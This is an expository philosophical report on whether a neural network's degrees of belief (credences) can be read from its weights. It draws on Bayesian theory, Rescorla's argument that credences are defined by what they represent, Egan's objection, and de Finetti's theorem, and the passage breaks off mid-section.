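# Whether a trained model's credences can be read from its parameters

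## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. Training sets these numbers through many small corrections. Researchers often describe networks in terms from Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical theory of reasoning and choice under uncertainty. They write that a network has a prior, is 90 per cent confident of an answer, or prefers one outcome to another, and some look for these states inside the network. Whether a network has such states depends partly on how networks work and partly on what a degree of belief is.

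A user pastes the morning's weather report into a conversation with a language model (a network that produces text by predicting what comes next) and asks about tomorrow. The model replies that the probability of rain is 0.7. Is 0.7 the model's own degree of belief, or just the sort of number that tends to follow a weather report? If the model does have a degree of belief, where in the network is it, and what makes that state a belief about rain rather than about wind or the wording of forecasts?

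Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a claim about a state the model is in. Keeling and Street think such states plausibly exist but call the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual measurements might miss these states even if they exist.

### Credence, evidence and choice

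A *credence* is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, ranging from 0 (outright disbelief) to 1 (certainty). An assignment of credences to a set of hypotheses is a *credal state*. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the philosopher Michael Rescorla notes that Bayesians now mostly treat credence as a primitive notion, which means they use it without stating what conditions a thing must meet to have credences. This does little harm when the believer is a person, but it is more of a problem for a network, because the dispute is over whether the network has any credences at all.

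A credence belongs to the believer and need not match any objective probability. In Rescorla's example, a coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, but someone who thinks it is fair has credence 0.5 in heads. A credence also differs from a belief about a probability. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France is different from believing that the chance of Paris being in France is 0.99. So the reply about rain could express either a credence of 0.7 in rain or near-certainty that the chance of rain is 0.7.

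According to the axioms of probability, each credence should lie between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis that covers every possible outcome should have credence 1. If two hypotheses cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true should equal the sum of their credences. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain should therefore have credence 0.3 in no rain. Bayesians treat these axioms as norms, which a believer can break, so answers that violate them do not by themselves show that a network has no credences.

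Evidence enters through Bayes's theorem. Write $H$ for a hypothesis and $E$ for a piece of evidence:

$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E|H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the *prior*, the credence in $H$ before the evidence. $P(E|H)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if $H$ is true, and $P(H|E)$ is the *posterior*, the credence in $H$ given the evidence. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.4 in rain tomorrow, and knows that a sharp fall in air pressure comes before 35 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. The probability of a fall followed by rain is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and the probability of a fall followed by a dry day is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, so $P(E)$ is 0.20 and the posterior is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.7. The theorem only relates credences that the forecaster has at one time. Conditionalisation is the further norm that the forecaster should adopt 0.7 as the new credence in rain after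 learning that the pressure has fallen.

*Utility* is a number for how strongly an agent favours an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the action will lead to it, and Bayesians hold that an agent should pick the action with the highest average. Say that carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. At credence 0.4 in rain, leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it stays at home. At 0.7 the figure drops to 3 and the umbrella comes along. (The zero and the unit are arbitrary here, so choices can at best fix utilities up to a change of scale.)

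The probabilities a model states can conflict with its choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give the example of a model that assigns an event a probability of 60 per cent and then turns down a bet on it at two to one. For an agent that values only money, the bet has an average gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 of the stake. The model may have no coherent credence, or a single credence may lie behind both responses, with one of them expressing it on a distorted scale. To distinguish these explanations, Smolin and Wilder treat the degree of belief as one hidden number, infer it from some of a model's answers to 16 different requests about the same case, and test how well it predicts the rest.

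### Weights, activations and probes

A network's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training and keeps fixed in use. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. Keeling and Street describe how a language model does this computation. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then recalculates these lists, with each block taking account of how the tokens relate to one another. The last block produces a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training compares the probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

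A language model assigns probabilities to tokens to estimate what text will follow, whereas a credence attaches to a whole proposition. *Are language models rational?* proposes deriving a credence from token probabilities by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?", adding up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, and dividing that sum by the total probability of assent and dissent. If assent gets 0.56, dissent 0.24 and evasive replies 0.20, this method gives the model a credence in *p* of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7.

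Keeling and Street show why such a figure needs care. The final step that turns logits into probabilities contains a setting called temperature, $T$, which the user chooses:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the logit for token $k$. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies and that "yes" has probability 0.7 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ it has 0.84, and at $T = 2$ it has 0.60, though the weights and the logits are the same throughout. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the one non-arbitrary choice. Even then, they say, nobody has described a mechanism that would make the model's credences show up reliably in the spread of its answers.

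Researchers can also examine the network's activations instead of its output. A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict some quantity from them. To build one for rain, an experimenter could run passages about wet and dry days through the network, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) reports the standard objection that correlations are easy to find. The standard remedy, he notes, is to alter the activations that the probe picks out and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. If the altered network starts recommending umbrellas, there is stronger evidence that it uses what the probe found. The number a probe returns is still an estimate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes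 its calibrated probe probabilities as estimates based on the model's representations, not direct observations of a uniquely defined credence.

### Two meanings of "parameter"

Engineers call the weights *parameters*. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a network's weights and its biases, which are constants the network adds as it computes. This report counts biases as weights too.

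Statisticians also use "parameter" for the quantities that pick one probability distribution out of a family. Tomorrow's noon temperature could take any value in a range, so a credal state about it is described by a curve, called a *probability density*. The credence that the temperature falls between two values is the area under the curve between them. The statistical parameters of a bell curve, or Gaussian, are its mean and its variance, which measures how spread out it is. A forecaster's credal state might fit a bell curve with mean 15 and variance 4 when temperature is measured in degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the same credal state has mean 59 and variance 12.96. A choice of coordinates or units for describing a distribution is a *parameterisation*.

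Rescorla argues that a credal state is defined by what it represents, not by the numbers used to describe it. The argument concerns parameters in the statistician's sense, which can change when, for example, temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, even though the credal state stays the same. Whether it applies to a network's weights is a separate question, because weights are part of the mechanism, and changing one will usually change what the network computes.

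The two senses can overlap, however, because a physical system may use stored numbers to encode a distribution. Rescorla describes two ways of doing this. In *parametric encoding*, the system records, say, a mean and a variance, which together fix a credence for every interval of temperatures. This is useful because a finite system could not list credences for infinitely many intervals. In *sampling encoding*, the system draws outcomes at random, and its credence in rain is the chance that a draw comes out rainy. It need not store a mean or a variance. A network might use either encoding, use some other one, or have no credences to encode. Applying the philosophical argument to weights therefore requires first showing that the weights, or the activations they produce, encode credences in some such way.

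### Four things called a prior

"Prior" causes more confusion than "parameter", because people who work on networks use it for at least four things.

Before training begins, a program fills in the weights at random. For Mingard and colleagues a network's prior is the probability that it computes a given function $f$ when its weights come from that random draw:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[N(\Theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\Theta)\, d\Theta$$

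$\Theta$ stands for the weights and $P_{\text{par}}$ for the distribution they are drawn from; the bracketed term is 1 when the network with those weights computes $f$, and 0 otherwise. They made 100 million draws for networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output, which can compute about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions, and found a strong bias toward simple ones. This prior depends on the network's design and on how its starting weights are chosen. It assigns probabilities to functions, not to claims about the world such as whether it will rain tomorrow. After training, the network has one set of weights and computes one function.

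*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) uses "prior" to mean a tendency, learned in training, to favor common tokens over a correct answer. The experimenters had the language model Llama 3 guess the solution to a cipher puzzle before it received the encoded text. They then compared the ranking of tokens in that blind guess with rankings they extracted from each layer after it received the text. The rankings from some layers resembled the blind ranking, and others did not. Such a tendency could make a model write "rain" after "Manchester" whatever the forecast. It would come from word frequencies, which may or may not reflect a view about Manchester.

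A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, and researchers call this in-context learning. "Prior" then names the starting point. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suppose that pretraining gives a model a space of latent concepts, such as a persona it might adopt, and that the prompt supplies evidence for one concept against its complement:

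$$\log O_{\text{after}} = \log O_{\text{before}} + \log B$$

$O_{\text{before}}$ and $O_{\text{after}}$ are the odds on the concept before and after the prompt, and $B$ is the probability of the prompt if the concept holds divided by its probability if it does not. The first term on the right is the prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the model need not look this term up and add to it. The model computes something close to the answers Bayes's rule would give, without running the rule over a prior that someone has written down. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) accepts that training examples can convey a prior in this way, but adds that predicting well on average is not enough to show that a model behaves as a Bayesian would.

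Last, a prior can be a credence about the world, such as the forecaster's before the pressure fell. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to recover such priors from OpenAI's GPT-4. They chained its inferences together so that, in theory, the chain would end up sampling from the prior. They applied the method to everyday quantities, where the results resembled human priors, and then to speculative questions such as when superhuman AI will arrive.

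The prior elicited by asking a model for it may differ from the one the model uses when it learns from a prompt. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests whether the distributions a model supplies on request match those implied by its predictions from examples.

### Standing and occurrent credences

A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls such a belief dispositional and contrasts it with an *occurrent* one, which is active at the time. He says that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. The same division applies to credences. A *standing* credence has to outlast any one conversation, and the weights remain after a conversation's activations are gone.

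The 0.7 for rain is at best an occurrent credence. It depends on a weather report that the user pasted in that morning, and the weights date from before the report existed, so they are the wrong place to look for the 0.7 itself. The weights could hold whatever turns such a report into a number like 0.7, along with more general standing credences, for instance that Lisbon gets more rain in November than in July.

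It is also unclear what has the credence. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates: the base model, an instance of it (the model together with the text so far), and a persona the model takes on. In one experiment, they let a model reason for a while, split the run into separate continuations, and elicited a degree of belief from each. The beliefs shifted as the model reasoned, and they conclude that it sometimes makes sense to credit an instance with beliefs that differ from the base model's.

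### Individuating, realising, revealing

Three questions about the 0.7 are easy to confuse. One is what *individuates* a credence, or makes a state a credence of 0.7 in rain and not a credence in something else, or a hope. Chalmers finds two ideas behind most philosophical answers, information and use. A state might be about rain because it correlates with rain, or did so in training. Or it might be about rain because of what it causes, such as advice to take an umbrella. Smolin and Wilder mention a more permissive view, interpretationism, which gives little weight to a system's internal mechanism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

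Another question is what *realises* the credence, that is, which physical or computational state it consists in. Keeling and Street point out that attributing credences to models assumes that neurons in a person and computation in a network can realise the same credence. If so, someone could know what a credence of 0.7 in rain is without knowing which weights or activations to inspect.

Another question is what evidence reveals a credence. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street observe that probes could do this even if the activations were desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. The probe would then be accurate without having found credences.

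## The argument that credences are individuated by what they represent

Rescorla draws his account of what individuates a credence from psychology, where researchers use Bayesian models to explain how people see, move and navigate. His main example is dead reckoning, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. People who navigate this way tend to overshoot their target. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues explain the error by supposing that people have a prior that favours slow speeds. The prior makes them underestimate their speed, so they think they have covered less ground than they have and go too far.

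Rescorla is a realist about such models. He holds that when one explains the data well, there is good reason to think people have internal states roughly like the ones it describes. An instrumentalist would reply that the model only predicts behaviour. The argument about individuation assumes realism, so it concerns what credences are in a system that has them and cannot show that a particular system, such as a network, has any.

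### One curve, many priors

The model describes the slow-speed prior with a density curve that peaks at zero and slopes downwards. The curve only maps numbers to numbers, and Rescorla points out that it could also describe a prior over sizes or distances. But a prior favouring small sizes would not explain why people overshoot a target. The two priors share a curve but explain different things, so there must be more to a prior than its curve.

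According to Rescorla, the curve leaves out what the hypotheses are about. The slow-speed prior assigns a credence to the hypothesis that the navigator's speed is between, say, 1 and 2 metres per second. Whether that hypothesis is true depends on the navigator's speed, not on the sizes of nearby objects. Rescorla calls a property of a mental state representational if it helps determine when the state would be true, accurate or fulfilled. Being about speed is such a property, and he concludes that representational properties help individuate credal states.

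The positive half of this conclusion rests on scientific practice. Researchers identify the priors in their models by stating what the priors are about, usually in the text around the formula, and Rescorla argues that nobody has found another way to identify them that preserves the explanations. This support is weaker than the point about curves, because someone might still find a way to tell priors apart without mentioning what they represent, whereas two priors with the same curve show conclusively that the curve is not enough to identify a prior.

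One candidate account, from *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind*, individuates types of credence by their rational causal powers, which are the powers a state exercises when its owner reasons or acts as the norms of rationality require. Suppose that a high credence in rain leads a person to expect wet streets and take an umbrella, and also contributes to a fallacy about probability. An alien or an artificial intelligence could have the same type of credence without being prone to the fallacy, because only the rational powers are essential. However, this account may still depend on representation. Expecting wet streets is a rational response to a state about rain and an odd response to a state about wind, so it is hard to tell which powers are rational without first knowing what the state is about.

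### Many curves, one prior

A single prior can also have many curves. Suppose that a navigator's prior over its own speed is exponential with a mean of 1 metre per second, so that the density at a speed of $x$ metres per second is $p(x) = e^{-x}$. To describe the same prior in feet per second, Rescorla gives the formula

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y/k)}{k}$$

where $y$ is the speed in feet per second and $k$ is 3.28084, the number of feet in a metre. The new curve is $k$ times as wide, so it has to be $k$ times lower to keep the total area at 1. At 1 metre per second the density is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. The same speed is 3.28 feet per second, where the new curve has a density of 0.368 / 3.28084 = 0.112. A density is a probability per unit of speed, and a foot per second is a smaller unit.

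The probability that the speed is below 1 metre per second is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.632, under both curves. Someone who switches from metres to feet gets a new curve but keeps the same credences.

Could the prior be the probability distribution over numbers that the curve generates, if it is not the curve itself? Rescorla's answer is no, because that distribution changes too. The interval of numbers from 0 to 1 has probability 0.632 if the numbers stand for metres per second and 0.263 if they stand for feet per second. He expresses the relation between the two levels like this:

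$$P(X^{-1}[a,b]) = \mu([a,b])$$

$X$ is the rule that gives each speed its number in the chosen units, and $X^{-1}[a,b]$ is the set of speeds whose numbers fall between $a$ and $b$. $\mu$ is the distribution over numbers, and $P$ assigns credences to sets of speeds. Switching from metres to feet changes both $X$ and $\mu$, but the two changes cancel out, so $P$ stays the same. Rescorla holds that only $P$ is psychologically real. People chose metres and feet by convention, and he sees no reason to think that the human navigation system uses either.

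Even with the units fixed, if one curve describes a credal state, infinitely many do, because changing a curve's height at a single point doesn't change any area under it.

Multiplying by a constant stretches a curve but leaves its peak at the same speed. Other changes of coordinates can move the peak. Let $u$ be the natural logarithm of the speed in metres per second. The density of the exponential prior in terms of $u$ is

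$$r(u) = e^{u - e^{u}}$$

which peaks at $u = 0$, a speed of 1 metre per second. Under the original curve the peak was at a standstill.

| Coordinates | Density at 1 m/s | Speed at the peak | Probability of a speed below 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres per second | 0.368 | 0 m/s | 0.632 |
| Feet per second | 0.112 | 0 m/s | 0.632 |
| Logarithm of speed in m/s | 0.368 | 1 m/s | 0.632 |

So if "most probable" means the peak of the density, which speed the navigator considers most probable depends on the coordinates. Speeds can't be ranked by their probabilities instead, because each exact speed has probability zero. The median does not depend on the coordinates. In all of them, the navigator thinks its speed is as likely as not to be below 0.693 metres per second.

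This matters to anyone who infers a credal state from a single estimate. Rescorla notes that the best estimate is often the peak of the density, but that it can lie far from the peak if near misses also have utility. Suppose the navigator with the exponential prior wins a prize for guessing its speed to within 0.1 metres per second. Its best guess is 0.1 metres per second, close to the peak on the ordinary scale. If the prize is for guessing to within 10 per cent, its best guess is 1.00 metres per second, the peak on the logarithmic scale. The navigator's credences are the same in both cases, and the guesses differ because the two prizes allow different margins of error.

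### What credences attach to

Credences attach to hypotheses. In the standard axioms of probability, a hypothesis is a set of outcomes, but the axioms don't specify what an outcome is. Rescorla considers three candidates. Outcomes could be possible worlds (complete ways for things to be), so that the hypothesis that a creature is moving at 1 to 2 metres per second is the set of worlds where it is. They could be physical magnitudes, so that the hypothesis is a set of speeds. Or they could be mental representations that attribute a speed to something, as a sentence or a map might. Rescorla prefers mental representations but does not argue for them, and he thinks his account of credal states works with any of the three.

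Whether outcomes are worlds, widths or mental representations affects how finely credences divide. A mile is exactly 1.609344 kilometres, but a language model might well give one probability to a lake's being more than a mile wide and another to its being more than 1.609344 kilometres wide. If outcomes are worlds or widths, these are the same hypothesis, so the model would have conflicting credences in it, or no definite credence. If outcomes are mental representations, there may be two hypotheses, each with its own credence. Units could then matter as part of how the system represents widths, rather than as a scientist's convention. Rescorla thinks that human navigation may use no units, but a model that learned about lakes from text full of miles and kilometres could use them.

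### How a brain might encode a credal state

A realist has to suppose that something in the brain encodes credences, but need not say what. Neuroscientists have developed detailed proposals for both parametric and sampling encoding, though Rescorla says that none is well confirmed yet.

In one parametric scheme, a population of neurons encodes a bell curve. Each neuron has a preferred value, the one it responds to most strongly, and each firing counts as a vote for that value. The mean of the curve is the average of the preferred values, weighted by votes, and the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of votes. Suppose three neurons prefer speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and fire 2, 6 and 2 times. The encoded mean is (2 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 2 metres per second. If they fire 4, 12 and 4 times, the mean is still 2 but the variance is half as large, so the system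 is more confident. The same firing counts in neurons that respond to size would represent a credence about size, so reading a credence from the counts requires knowing what the neurons respond to.

Under a sampling scheme, a neuron's membrane voltage might serve as a random draw, with the chances of different voltages encoding credences. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* develops this idea into an account of one important kind of credence. Icard proposes that a person has an internal model that generates possible situations, and that the person's credence in an event is roughly how often the model would generate that event.

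Icard illustrates this with a small network called a Boltzmann machine. It has five units, labelled chair, lamp, window, stove and sink, which can each be on or off, and a weight for every pair. The program repeatedly picks a unit at random, adds up the weights that connect it to the units that are on, and switches it on with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is that sum. If $s$ is 0 the probability is 0.5, and if $s$ is 2 it is 0.88. After enough steps, the pattern of units is a random draw of a room. To ask about rooms with a window and a lamp, the experimenter holds those two units on and lets the others vary. With Icard's weights, such a room contains a chair with probability 0.81, and a room with a stove and a sink contains one with probability 0.24. The probability of a stove is 0.30, rising to 0.56 if there is a sink.

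Ten weights are enough to fix all of these probabilities, including 80 different conditional ones. Icard uses this to answer the objection that no mind could store so many credences. Each probability is a propensity of the machine as it runs, and isn't written down anywhere. But the weights don't determine what the probabilities are about. The figure of 0.81 is about chairs only because Icard labelled a unit "chair". If the labels were instead five symptoms of an illness, the same weights would give one of the symptoms a probability of 0.81.

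Any random process has propensities, and Icard claims that some of them encode a person's own uncertainty. Labels alone do not make a propensity a credence. It also matters how the process relates to what the person perceives, and especially how the person uses its results in speech and action. For example, a person might draw several possible situations from the model, add up how well each available action would turn out in them, and take the action with the highest total. As the number of draws grows, this comes closer to maximising expected utility. By the same standard, we cannot conclude that the chances of a language model's tokens are its credences just because it draws them at random. Icard also allows that not every credence works like this. His own confidence that P and NP, two classes of computational problem, are distinct comes from expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not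 from imagining more situations in which they are distinct.

### Whether probability is part of the content

If a credence of 0.7 in rain represents something, it could represent either rain or a 0.7 probability of rain. Gross discusses this choice for perception in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, a commentary on Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Shea's theory implies that perceptual systems represent probabilities. The alternative is that the probability belongs to the attitude, which is the stance a system takes to a content. For example, one person can believe that it is cold while another hopes that it is. Credences in rain would then be stronger or weaker attitudes to the same content. Gross reports that Rescorla has this alternative in mind.

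The attitude view seems to demand less of the believer, since a young child can be fairly confident that it is cold without having a concept of probability. Gross doubts that this settles the matter for perception, because evolution may have built in the capacity to represent probabilities, so that a child doesn't have to learn it. On the attitude view, we also don't have to say which objective probabilities the represented ones are supposed to match. But many Bayesian models seem to assume that there are objective probabilities anyway, for example when they describe how noisily the senses respond to a stimulus.

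On the other side, a single perception might carry high confidence about an object's colour and low confidence about its shape. It is easier to attach a probability to each part of the content than to give one attitude two strengths. But Gross knows of no clear case in which a model of perception needs such a state, and he leaves the dispute open.

Rescorla's argument holds on either view, but its conclusion needs to be stated more carefully on the attitude view. On that view, credences of 0.6 and 0.7 in rain have the same content, so a credence would have to be individuated by its strength as well as by what it represents. On the content view, the strength is part of what the credence represents.

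### Egan's objection

The philosopher Frances Egan denies that an internal state is the state it is partly because it represents speed or size. On her function-theoretic view, as Rescorla describes it, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. She treats any description of what the mechanism represents in the world as a gloss, which helps scientists connect the theory to the abilities they want to explain but is not part of the explanation.

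Rescorla objects that this gets the explanation backwards. Saying that a navigator estimates its speed as 5 explains nothing without units, because the speed matters, not the number. Changing the units would change the mathematical description but not the state. Egan called this "very puzzling". She replied that saying a device adds does not commit anyone to base-10 notation, and that saying a mind approximates Bayes's theorem likewise reflects no arbitrary choice. Rescorla agrees with her about addition and the theorem. But he answers that the density used to describe a credal state depends on the choice of units, and that Egan's reply gives no reason to treat the density as real.

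Both have a point. Bayes's theorem works the same way on densities in metres and in feet, and the two results describe the same credences, so Egan can point to a mathematical operation that does not depend on units. But the operation is the same for speeds and sizes, so it cannot distinguish a slow-speed prior from a small-size one. The remaining disagreement is over whether an explanation of overshooting has to distinguish the two priors by what they represent.

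Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, writes that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. She does allow for "mathematical contents", so the states of a system that adds can stand for the numbers added and their sum. A full theory also has what she calls an ecological component, which covers facts about the normal environment, including which internal structures vary with which things outside. One could then explain overshooting by saying that an internal quantity usually rises and falls with speed, that it runs low in these conditions, and that the navigator therefore stops late. Rescorla would object that "overshoot" already implies a goal, and so a state that represents a place. A commenter on the blog made a similar complaint, and Egan replied that scientists may well describe what they want to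 explain in such terms, but the explanation itself need not be representational. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, she again rejects the presumption that theories of cognitive abilities must be fundamentally representational.

Egan's argument relies partly on cases where the scientist seems to choose the content. A frog's internal state may correlate with flies, food and small dark moving things. Egan thinks a scientist may choose among these depending on whether the question is about the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the workings of its prey-catching mechanism. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that difficulty in saying exactly what a state represents does not show that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on anyone's interests. This seems right for the slow-speed prior. It may be debatable whether the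 prior concerns speed or distance covered per step, but reading it as a prior about the colour of the floor would not explain overshooting as well.

Egan's book, like Rescorla's, compares mental states to measured quantities. Orlandi quotes her as saying that people "gloss the physical magnitude temperature using the real numbers", without supposing that temperature has all the properties of numbers. Egan thinks the words "that it is raining" similarly pick out a state in someone's head, much as "20°C" picks out a temperature, and the state need not have the features of the words. Rescorla uses the comparison to separate numbers from the speeds a mind represents, while Egan uses it to separate descriptions of a state from the state. Orlandi calls Egan's comparison illuminating but questions how far it extends to belief, because choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary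 than choosing which belief or other attitude to ascribe to someone.

Other critics question whether the mathematical part of a theory can stand alone. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that Egan's mathematical contents fail standard requirements on a theory of content, such as being determinate. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends the explanatory role of content in neuroscience against her. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies examine how neuroscientists find a vehicle, the physical structure that carries a content. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something in the experiment, such as a cue, provisionally treat the activity as representing it, and then revise their view of both the vehicle and its content. Mace and Roskies argue that if scientists need content to find the vehicles, it is artificial to place content outside the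 theory.

Egan holds that Bayesian models in psychology do not yet describe the internal mechanism, so nobody can tell what representations they are committed to. In a trained network, by contrast, researchers can inspect every weight and every step of the calculation, but they still lack a way to tell which of those numbers, if any, work together as a vehicle. Mace and Roskies describe this difficulty.

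### Two networks with identical weights

Rescorla's argument is about curves. To see whether it carries over to weights, hold the weights fixed and vary what the network learned about.

Two copies of a small network could start with the same weights and each learn, from a series of measurements, to output the probability that the next one will be below 1. One copy gets speeds in metres per second from a radar gun, and the other gets sizes in metres from a tape measure. If the numbers and their order happen to be the same, and nothing else about the training differs, the program performs the same calculation twice and both copies end up with the same weights. Both then output the same probability, say 0.632. If the copies have credences, and if Rescorla is right, one has a credence of 0.632 that a speed is below 1 metre per second, and the other has a credence of 0.632 that a size is below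 1 metre. These credences differ although the weights are the same, so the weights alone cannot individuate them.

This needs the premise that facts outside the network help to settle what its states represent, which the point about curves does not supply. Several accounts of representation support that premise. On Shea's account, as Gross explains it, an internal state represents a condition if it carries usable information about that condition, and if carrying this information helps to explain how the system came to perform its task reliably, for instance through learning. Training succeeded in one copy because its states correlated with speed, and in the other because they correlated with size. Icard's requirement that a propensity connect with perception and action also distinguishes the copies, provided that, say, one guides a car's brakes and the other sorts parcels.

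People can use a network for something other than what it was trained to do. Suppose that someone unplugs the radar gun after training and feeds the speed network parcel sizes. If content depends on what the network learned from, its states are still about speed and now misrepresent what is in front of it. If content depends on current use, its states are about size as soon as its output is used to sort parcels. The second answer is tempting for a device Orlandi mentions, the aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure but can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Rescorla's argument does not settle which answer is right, but anyone who wants to attribute a particular credence to a repurposed network has to choose one.

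Egan would describe the two copies differently. They compute the same function by the same mechanism, so for her they are in the same kind of state, and "speed" and "size" belong to the gloss. But she too holds that a state of that kind could have had another content, so she agrees that the weights do not settle what the state is about. Orlandi thinks that Egan assumes too much in calling such states the same kind. If the auditory system performed the same calculation on sounds that the visual system performs on light, it would remain an open question whether their states were of one kind. (Egan makes a related complaint about Shea's theory. Shea reports her objections that it contains an unacknowledged pragmatic element and leaves content with no explanatory work to do.)

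The account in *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* could imply that the copies have the same credence or different ones, depending on which causal powers count. If only powers inside the network count, the copies have the same powers and presumably the same credence. If the power to slow a car that is going too fast also counts, the copies differ.

A particular credence also does not require particular weights. One system could store the exponential prior over speed as the number 1, its mean in metres per second. Another could store 3.28, its mean in feet per second, and a third could store no mean and produce random speeds with the right frequencies. On Rescorla's account, all three could have the same credal state, although their internal numbers have little in common.

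The argument leaves open whether someone could learn a network's credences by examining its weights, because a state can be revealed by something that does not individuate it. Anyone who knows a thermometer's scale can read the temperature from the height of the mercury, although the height is not the temperature. Someone who knows that the first copy was trained on readings from a radar gun, and that its output operates a car's brakes, can likewise use its weights to work out the credence it gives to speeds below 1 metre per second. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hypotheses, and specifying those hypotheses requires facts of this kind.

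The two copies are also a special case. They can have the same weights because a bare column of numbers looks the same whether it records speeds or sizes. Text about speed would generally train different weights from text about size, because writers mention speed together with limits, fines and wind, and size together with shoes and parcels. A language model also comes with a table that matches tokens to the numbers it computes with, which is needed to put text into the model. With the table and some knowledge of the training text, a researcher has a good deal of evidence about what the model's internal states concern, even though the weights don't give those states their subject matter.

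## What predictions and internal dynamics determine about belief

A network's behaviour might determine how strong its credences are, even though its weights do not determine what those credences are about. Some mathematical results work back to a credal state from all the predictions a system would make, while others start from how its internal state changes with each input.

### De Finetti's theorem

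Someone about to watch a long series of coin tosses could assign a probability to every possible sequence of results. These probabilities are *exchangeable* if reordering a sequence never changes its probability, so that heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable probabilities for an endless series predicts as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias and they had a prior over it. Costa (2025), in *From exchangeability to rational belief*, gives the formula:

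$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\mu(\theta)$$

The $x$'s are the results of $n$ tosses, $s$ is the number of heads, $\theta$ is the bias, and $\mu$ is the distribution over biases. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) includes in its statement of the theorem that only one $\mu$ fits the predictions. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), $\mu$ encodes beliefs about the long-run frequency of heads. A complete set of exchangeable predictions therefore fixes a credal state about that frequency, and an observer can work it out without looking inside the system.

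A forecaster with a uniform prior thinks a coin's bias toward heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After three heads and one tail, the posterior density is $20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Its mean, 4/6, is the forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss.

In a Pólya urn that starts with one red and one black ball, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Red stands for heads. After three reds and a black, the urn contains four red balls and two black ones, so the next ball is red with probability 4/6. The agreement extends to whole sequences. The urn produces red, red, black, red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, and the integral of $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ from 0 to 1 is also 1/20.

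The urn stores only the numbers of red and black balls, with no bias and no distribution over biases. If a machine used such an urn to predict coin tosses, and its predictions expressed credences, then with four red balls and two black it would have credence 0.81 that the coin will land heads more than half the time in the long run. Predictions can therefore determine a credence that no stored number represents.

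Those two "ifs" matter because an urn has no credences by itself, and the theorem doesn't give it any. As Rescorla's argument would lead one to expect, the theorem also can't establish that red stands for heads rather than rainy days.

### All the predictions, and in any order

A single prediction reveals very little about the beliefs behind it. Three people could each give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of a coin, even if one is certain that the coin is fair, one has a uniform prior over its bias, and one is certain that it has either two heads or two tails. After one head, they would give another head probabilities of 0.5, 0.67 and 1, respectively. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the general point that next-step predictions alone do not uniquely determine the distribution over biases, whereas whole sequences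 do.

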